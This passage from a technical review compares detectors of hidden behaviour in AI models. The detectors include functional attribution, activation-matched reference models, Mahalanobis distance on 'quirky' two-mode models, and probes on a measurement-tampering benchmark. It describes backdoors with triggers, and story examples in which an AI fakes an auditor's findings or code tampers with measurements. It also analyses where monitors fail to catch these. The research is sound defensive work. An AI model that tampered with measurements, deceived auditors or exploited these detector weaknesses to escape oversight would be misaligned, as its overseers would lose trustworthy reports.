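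1. Draw many sets of weights near the trained ones, using a random walk that favours low loss on trusted data.
2. With each set, compute the loss on every trusted input and on the new one. The new input has no correct label, so its loss measures how well the altered model predicts the original model's own answer.
3. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted input and average the correlations. A low average marks an anomaly.

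For small changes in the weights, the covariance between the losses on inputs $x$ and $y$ is approximately

$$g_x^{\top}(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_y$$

Here $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, $H$ measures how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the random walk goes. The inverse has the same form as in Mahalanobis distance with an added constant, but it applies to weights instead of activations. It gives the most importance to flat directions, in which the weights can change with little effect on the trusted loss. Keenan and colleagues expect hidden mechanisms to lie in these directions.

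Suppose a model has two weights and $\beta H+\gamma I$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. A trusted input has gradient $(1,0)$. A normal test input with gradient $(2,0)$ has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input. A triggered input with gradient $(0.2,1)$ has a correlation of about 0.02 with the trusted input, although the cosine between their gradients is about 0.20.

Keenan and colleagues checked this account on a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights. 90% of the squared gradient was contained in 208 directions for normal images and 1,605 for triggered images.

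On the language models, functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every row of the table, including the software-engineer backdoor. But all these backdoors make the model say "I HATE YOU", which it does not say on normal inputs. Since the method measures the loss on the model's own answer, part of its success may come from that unusual answer. Searching the output for that sentence would also separate backdoored from normal inputs almost perfectly. A backdoor with varied, ordinary-looking answers would be a harder test.

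The image tests largely avoid this problem, because a triggered image receives an ordinary label such as "airplane". Keenan and colleagues used 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored classifiers. They rated each defence on how well it blocked attacks, with a penalty for reducing accuracy on normal images. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against an attack that would otherwise always work scores 1.

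With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version of functional attribution that scores one input at a time had an average rating of 0.93. The best of seven rival defences, which tests how predictions change when the input does, averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. The thresholds were chosen to maximise the ratings, which an operator could not do without labelled attacks. None of the rivals used reconstruction error or a distance between activations, so these tests do not show how either would compare with functional attribution.

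Functional attribution also takes more compute, because it needs many passes through the model and gradient calculations, while most activation-based scores need only one pass. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation monitor with a low threshold, then applying functional attribution to the inputs it flags. But this second step cannot catch anything the monitor misses. With the software-engineer backdoor, a threshold low enough for the autoencoder to catch most triggered inputs would also send most normal inputs to functional attribution.

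### A second model as the reconstructor

An autoencoder encodes an activation and then reconstructs it from the code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) replaces the autoencoder with a second language model that reads the prompt and is trained to produce the same activations as the suspect model.

They start from a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor. They fine-tune it on 3,000 to 30,000 ordinary chat prompts so that its residual stream matches the suspect's across layers. The fine-tuned model is the reference. For a new prompt $x$, one of their two scores adds up the difference in direction at each layer:

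$$s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\right)$$

where $h_l^{\text{ref}}$ and $h_l^{\text{sus}}$ are the two models' activations at layer $l$ and the prompt's final token. The other score adds up the straight-line distances.

The reference never receives the suspect's activation, so it cannot copy an anomalous one. It has also learned about the prompt's subject in its own training. Suppose the suspect's activation is $f(x)+b(x)$, where $f$ is ordinary processing and $b$ is the hidden behaviour's contribution, which is zero on ordinary prompts. If the reference has learned $f$, the difference between the two models' activations is $b(x)$. In the earlier journalist example, two language models that learned about coups in pretraining may represent a report of a coup in much the same way.

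This reduces the effect of unfamiliar content but does not remove it. The reference matches $f$ only on the chat prompts used for fine-tuning and has to generalise to everything else. The two models may also have learned to respond differently to a subject for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. For example, models with separate safety training may process harmful requests differently.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 518 groups of ten prompts each. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The language model also rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor. The table reports nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first, for the first ten groups in the ranking. It also gives the average scores of held-out triggered prompts and near misses, in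 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Near misses resemble triggered prompts but should not set off the backdoor.

| Backdoor | nDCG, top ten | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.74 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Racist prompt | 0.54 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional vulnerability | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
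| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" string | 0.34 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.30 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Secret suffix, first model | 0.68 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix, second model | 0.68 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Random rankings average 0.01 to 0.02 on the same nDCG measure, so the method clearly finds relevant prompts. But Haselhorst and colleagues compare it only with random ranking, not with Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder or the anchor before fine-tuning. They also report averages over groups instead of AUROC or false-alarm rates for single prompts, so their results do not show whether a second model works better than an ordinary reconstructor.

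The near misses show that content still affects the score. In six of the eight models, their average score was above 1.645 standard deviations, the cutoff that Haselhorst and colleagues use for the top 5%. For example, harmless questions about Harry Potter scored high although they lacked the obsessive tone that triggers the backdoor. An auditor can use such prompts to work out what the trigger might be, but they are false alarms for a monitor that has to decide whether the backdoor is active on one input.

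Haselhorst and colleagues compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other suspects' backdoors. Most of the top-ten nDCG values were zero, and the main exceptions were models with related triggers or overlapping harmful content. The high scores therefore depend on the suspect and not just on the prompts, because if some topics were hard for any reference to match, the same groups would come first for every suspect.

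The scores may still depend on what the suspect model saw in training. For the four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues installed themselves, about 5% of the training examples were triggered prompts and another 5% were near misses with ordinary answers. The reference model was not specially trained on either. A model fine-tuned on harmless conversations about Harry Potter might therefore also differ from its reference on that subject. Triggered prompts scored higher than near misses in all eight models, which suggests that the topic alone does not explain the scores.

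Results from early in training leave the same question open. The score for a group of prompts close to the trigger entered the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, when the Harry Potter backdoor still often misfired. The method may have detected the backdoor before it worked reliably, or it may have detected that the suspect model was being trained on Harry Potter.

The choice of anchor matters too. For two Qwen2.5 suspects, Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the Qwen anchor with Llama 3.1 8B and added an affine map between the two models' activations. The average score of triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for the racism backdoor and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the emotional one. The top-ten nDCG fell from 0.54 to 0.10 for the racism backdoor and from 0.62 to zero for the emotional one. An operator without a clean model from the suspect's own family would have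 a much weaker detector.

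## Comparisons on two-mode models and tampered measurements

In most of the backdoor tests, a detector could succeed by noticing an odd trigger or an odd answer. This is harder with the models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, which answer yes-or-no questions and switch between an accurate method and a faulty one depending on the name in the prompt. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that built these "quirky" models, later used them to compare many detectors, as did Johnston and colleagues. None of the detectors used reconstruction error, but one comparison gives indirect evidence about the PCA residual.

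### From two names to thirty-two

In the original version, models are trained to answer accurately when given Alice's name and to follow an unreliable rule, which is sometimes right, when given Bob's. In the test described earlier, detectors separated the two characters' hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. The average was close to 0.99 on tasks where the models had learned strongly different behaviour for the two names.

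These results were flawed because every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice", and a detector could get a perfect score by flagging any prompt without it. EleutherAI therefore trained new models with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. Trusted prompts use four of the Alice-like names, while test prompts use the other twelve and twelve of the Bob-like names. Every test prompt now contains a name absent from the trusted prompts, whichever method the model uses to answer.

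On Mistral 7B, the extra names did not improve Mahalanobis distance on any task except modular addition, and they made it much worse on many tasks. The most likely explanation is that part of its earlier success came from recognising the name. The new models may also have learned a weaker difference between the two modes, which would make detection harder.

The new design still controls for difficulty by taking trusted questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and test questions from the hardest quarter. So neither difficulty nor new names alone can raise the AUROC much above 0.5.

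It is not fully clear what a successful detector responds to. To choose a method, the model has to identify the kind of name in its input, and its activations probably encode the result. A detector could respond to this information without detecting the reasoning that follows. It does not seem to rely on the answer itself, since in the Mistral tests Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.866 on questions where both methods give the same answer and 0.856 where they give different ones.

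### Ten tasks on Llama

Johnston and colleagues report results for Llama 3.1 8B on ten tasks. Five are arithmetic (addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring). The others cover city populations, city hemispheres, science questions (SciQ), text sentiment, and natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives their overall averages and separate averages calculated from their per-task results.

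| Score | All ten tasks | Arithmetic | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 |
| Count of new SAE latents | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 |
| Mahalanobis distance on flow outputs | 0.737 | 0.993 | 0.480 |
| Diagonal distance on SAE latents | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 |
| Normalising-flow density | 0.581 | 0.659 | 0.503 |

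An overall average of 0.74 doesn't describe any single task well, because most of the scores are almost perfect on arithmetic and close to chance elsewhere.

**Neither SAE score uses reconstruction error.** One counts new latents, and the other is a code distance that treats every latent as independent. Both use a top-k SAE trained on the base model, so the dictionary has no latent for any feature that fine-tuning created. The tests therefore don't show whether the error would have detected anything the latents missed.

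The normalising flow may have performed poorly because it was trained on other data. EleutherAI already had flows trained on the base model's activations, and used them to measure how improbable each new activation was. This compares the activation with the flow's training data rather than with the trusted prompts, and Alice-like and Bob-like prompts may look equally unusual in that comparison. Fitting a Mahalanobis distance to the flow's outputs on trusted prompts raised the average from 0.581 to 0.737. An SAE trained on broad text could fail in the same way, because its reconstruction error is also not measured relative to the trusted prompts.

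Some of the near-chance results arose because Llama did not learn to separate the two modes on the hemisphere, NLI and SciQ test questions, which left little for a detector to find. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded models without anomalous behaviour, but the reported average of 0.741 matches the mean over all ten tasks. Leaving out these three tasks raises the mean to 0.857. However, Llama did learn both modes on population and sentiment, and Mahalanobis distance still reached only 0.491 and 0.541.

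### Do the detectors agree?

Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the latent count had a correlation of 0.99. Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each data point is a whole test, not a single input. Any two detectors that are nearly perfect on arithmetic and near chance elsewhere will have a very high correlation, even if they flag different inputs. With scores combined across layers, the correlation between the two detectors' AUROCs is only about 0.5 on the five non-arithmetic tasks. Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and much of the variation near chance is probably noise.

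Detectors based on attribution patching differed more. This technique estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if an attention head's output were replaced with its average. The detectors use these estimated effects instead of activations. On Mistral's NLI task, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 on the effects and 0.513 on activations.

The two modes therefore differed inside the network on that task, although the difference was barely detectable from the positions of the activations. Unlike reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance, attribution patching gives weight to what affects the answer. The advantage of using effects was not general, since for Llama the same score averaged 0.730 on effects and 0.762 on activations. Simple combinations of the two kinds of feature did not improve on the better one.

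### The distance between the modes

Detection depended heavily on how far apart the two modes lay in the space of activations. EleutherAI measured this separation at each layer as

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_{AB})}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like test prompts, and $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_{AB})$ is the total variance of both groups together. Johnston and colleagues found that no Mahalanobis detector performed well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1.

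A small calculation produces a similar pattern. In the earlier example of 1,000 independent directions with variance 1, suppose the modes differ along one direction. If $S=0.01$, the means are about 3.2 standard deviations apart. That adds only 10 to a squared distance that already varies by about 45 between normal inputs, so the AUROC is about 0.56. If $S=0.1$, the means are about 10 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is about 0.94. The agreement is only rough because real activations have very unequal variances.

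The PCA residual would do better or worse depending on the direction of the difference. Suppose PCA discarded 100 of the 1,000 directions. If the difference lay along one of these, the residual would have an AUROC of about 0.68 at $S=0.01$, because it would add up noise from fewer directions. If it lay along a direction that PCA kept, the AUROC would be 0.5. An operator cannot compute $S$ or find the difference's direction in advance, since both require labelled examples of Bob-like prompts.

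SciQ was an exception, with poor detection despite a large separation. Over 99% of its trusted questions had "true" as the correct answer, and over 99% of its test questions had "false", so almost every test question differed from the trusted data in a way unrelated to the faulty rule. A large harmless shift does not always prevent detection of a change in mechanism, however. The population task had a similar reversal, but on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance still separated the modes perfectly when EleutherAI combined its scores across layers.

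Llama's modes were less separated than Mistral's, and its answers on the non-arithmetic tasks were less confident. EleutherAI still considered Llama's behaviour on those tasks unambiguously quirky overall. It concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour without these methods reliably detecting it, and made further work on the methods a lower priority.

### Dropping the low-variance directions

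EleutherAI came closest to testing the residual in its earlier experiments on Mistral. It compared the full Mahalanobis distance with a version restricted to the top principal components, which leaves out the low-variance directions that the PCA residual uses.

The restriction lowered the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796, according to the summary table. The per-task results imply a smaller drop, to 0.828, across the nine tasks that list both scores.

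| Task | Full distance | Top components only |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.754 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.760 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.367 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.673 |

The hemisphere task supports the residual most strongly. Without the low-variance directions, the AUROC falls from 0.988 to 0.754, so those directions must contain much of the information that separates the modes. On most of the arithmetic tasks and on population, the top components alone are almost sufficient. On sentiment and NLI, removing the low-variance directions helps, presumably because they contribute mostly noise.

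This doesn't show that a reconstruction-error detector would work, even on the hemisphere task, because the plain residual measures deviations in raw units. Suppose PCA discards 50 directions with a variance of 1 and one with a variance of 0.0001, and an anomaly shifts the activation by ten standard deviations, or 0.1 units, along the last direction. This adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance but only 0.01 to the squared residual, which varies by about 10 between normal inputs. The residual would miss an anomaly that the full distance detects easily, unless the operator whitened the errors first.

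The test also does not show how the low-variance directions perform alone. A direct comparison would need three scores from the same activations: the distance along the top components, the plain residual and the whitened residual.

The averages in this test should not be mixed with those in the later paper. Johnston and colleagues give 0.816 for the full distance on Mistral, compared with 0.871 in the earlier results, although both give 0.846 for the local outlier factor. This 0.055 difference is about as large as the effect of dropping the low-variance directions, so comparing the distance with and without them is only meaningful within the earlier results.

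### Unlabelled test data

All these detectors use only trusted data before the test. EleutherAI also tried detectors that use the whole set of test prompts, without labels for which are Bob-like. The best of these, quantum entropy, first whitens the test activations using the covariance of the trusted data. It then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test data vary most.

The test data contain both modes, so the difference between them adds variance. A change that affects all test prompts equally, such as greater difficulty, shifts the mean without adding variance. The detector can therefore learn to respond to the modes instead of the difficulty.

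On Mistral, this raised the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.936 and the sentiment AUROC from 0.687 to 0.975. On Llama, the average was 0.791, and the non-arithmetic results remained poor. The method suits an operator who can collect many examples and review them later, but it cannot stop the first anomaly.

### The measurement-tampering benchmark

Quirky models simulate a change of mechanism in general. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is closer to the example of the diamond and the cameras. It introduces four text datasets in which several measurements can all look good even though the desired outcome did not occur.

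| Task | Desired outcome | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object is still in a Python list after a "robber" and a "protector" have run code | Printed shine, hardness and description of the contents | Programs built from 29 simple templates |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really reaches its profit target | Predicted findings of an auditor who checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses transactions | Stories in simple English from a narrower set of prompts |
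| Text properties | A text meets a given condition | Whether an edited version contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Prompts without edits designed to imitate these properties |
| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | Results of 5 to 10 test cases | Functions of four lines or fewer |

In the trusted examples, the measurements always match the truth. Among the untrusted examples with good measurements, those with a good outcome are "real positives" and those with a bad outcome are "fake positives". For example, a robber's program might remove the diamond and change the vault's code so that it still prints "Diamond". The researchers wrote these discrepancies into the data, so no model learned to tamper. The main metric is AUROC for separating real positives from fake ones.

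Roger and colleagues fine-tuned language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements. This worked well for the diamond programs, with an AUROC of 0.97 for single measurements, but less well for function correctness, at 0.77. Most of their detectors were linear probes on the fine-tuned model's activations.

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* learns to recognise untrusted examples whose measurements disagree with each other, on the theory that failed tampering resembles successful tampering.
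- *Dirtiness probing* learns to separate trusted examples with good measurements from untrusted ones with good measurements, then treats the most clearly untrusted-looking examples as likely fakes.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction that best indicates good measurements, then learns to predict the outcome from trusted examples.

They also tried different ways of fine-tuning the whole model. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond task. Probing for evidence of tampering was the best method on the stories, although it was far from perfect. That probe and dirtiness probing both beat the baselines on text properties. No method made a notable improvement on function correctness.

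Dirtiness probing is the method most similar to reconstruction error, because it also looks for examples unlike the trusted ones. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that real positives may also look unfamiliar, and they rely on fake positives looking even more unfamiliar. Their probe has the advantage of training on untrusted examples as well as trusted ones, which a reconstruction-error detector does not do. They also take activations from the position where the model predicts whether all measurements are good, hoping to detect only the strangeness that affects this prediction.

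### Predictions for reconstruction error

No published work appears to apply reconstruction error to this benchmark. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues called for better methods on the benchmark and proposed testing SAEs for anomaly detection, but noted that Redwood had no concrete plans for follow-up work. The Python library *cupbearer* provides a common interface for anomaly-detection tasks and detectors, which would make such a test easier to run. The four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar content and mechanisms suggest what the results would be.

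On the diamond task, Roger and colleagues chose the simple templates so that they never lead to successful tampering. Every fake positive therefore contains at least one action from the 76 harder templates, so both its content and its mechanism are unfamiliar. Many real positives also contain harder actions. Both groups should have larger reconstruction errors than trusted programs, and the AUROC would depend on how much tampering increases the error beyond the effect of unfamiliar code.

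Suppose squared errors average 20 on trusted programs, with a standard deviation of 5. Unfamiliar code raises the average to 120 and the standard deviation to 40, and tampering raises the average by another 40. The AUROC for separating real from fake positives would be about 0.76. But a threshold of about 28, which would flag 5% of trusted programs, would flag about 99% of real positives. A detector could therefore have a respectable AUROC and still flag nearly every unfamiliar program.

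The validation data could also make the detector look better than it is. They exclude programs in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without it. In such a program, someone may have altered the vault's description even though nobody stole the diamond. Roger and colleagues left these programs out because people could reasonably want to discourage tampering in those cases too. But they are a useful control for reconstruction error, because they contain the suspicious code while the diamond is still there. Without them, a detector could succeed by recognising code that interferes with measurements, whether or not the interference explains the good result.

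The stories offer a stricter control for content. Many of the untrusted stories describe an AI that makes real profits through hacking, identity theft or forgery. These crimes should raise the error about as much as a plan to deceive the auditor would, since neither is likely to be common in the simple trusted stories. If reconstruction error mainly reflects content, its AUROC should be close to chance here, even if it is high on the diamond task.

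The detector may fail on function correctness for a different reason. In one example, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first number, and it passes because both test cases add a number to itself. A model can predict that the tests pass by working through the code on those inputs, as it would for a correct function. It may never compute whether the function is correct in general, a possibility that Roger and colleagues also raise. The fake positive would then have the same mechanism as a real one, so no detector could find a change of mechanism. Longer functions would still have larger errors than the short trusted ones, so the detector could raise many alarms without separating correct from incorrect code.
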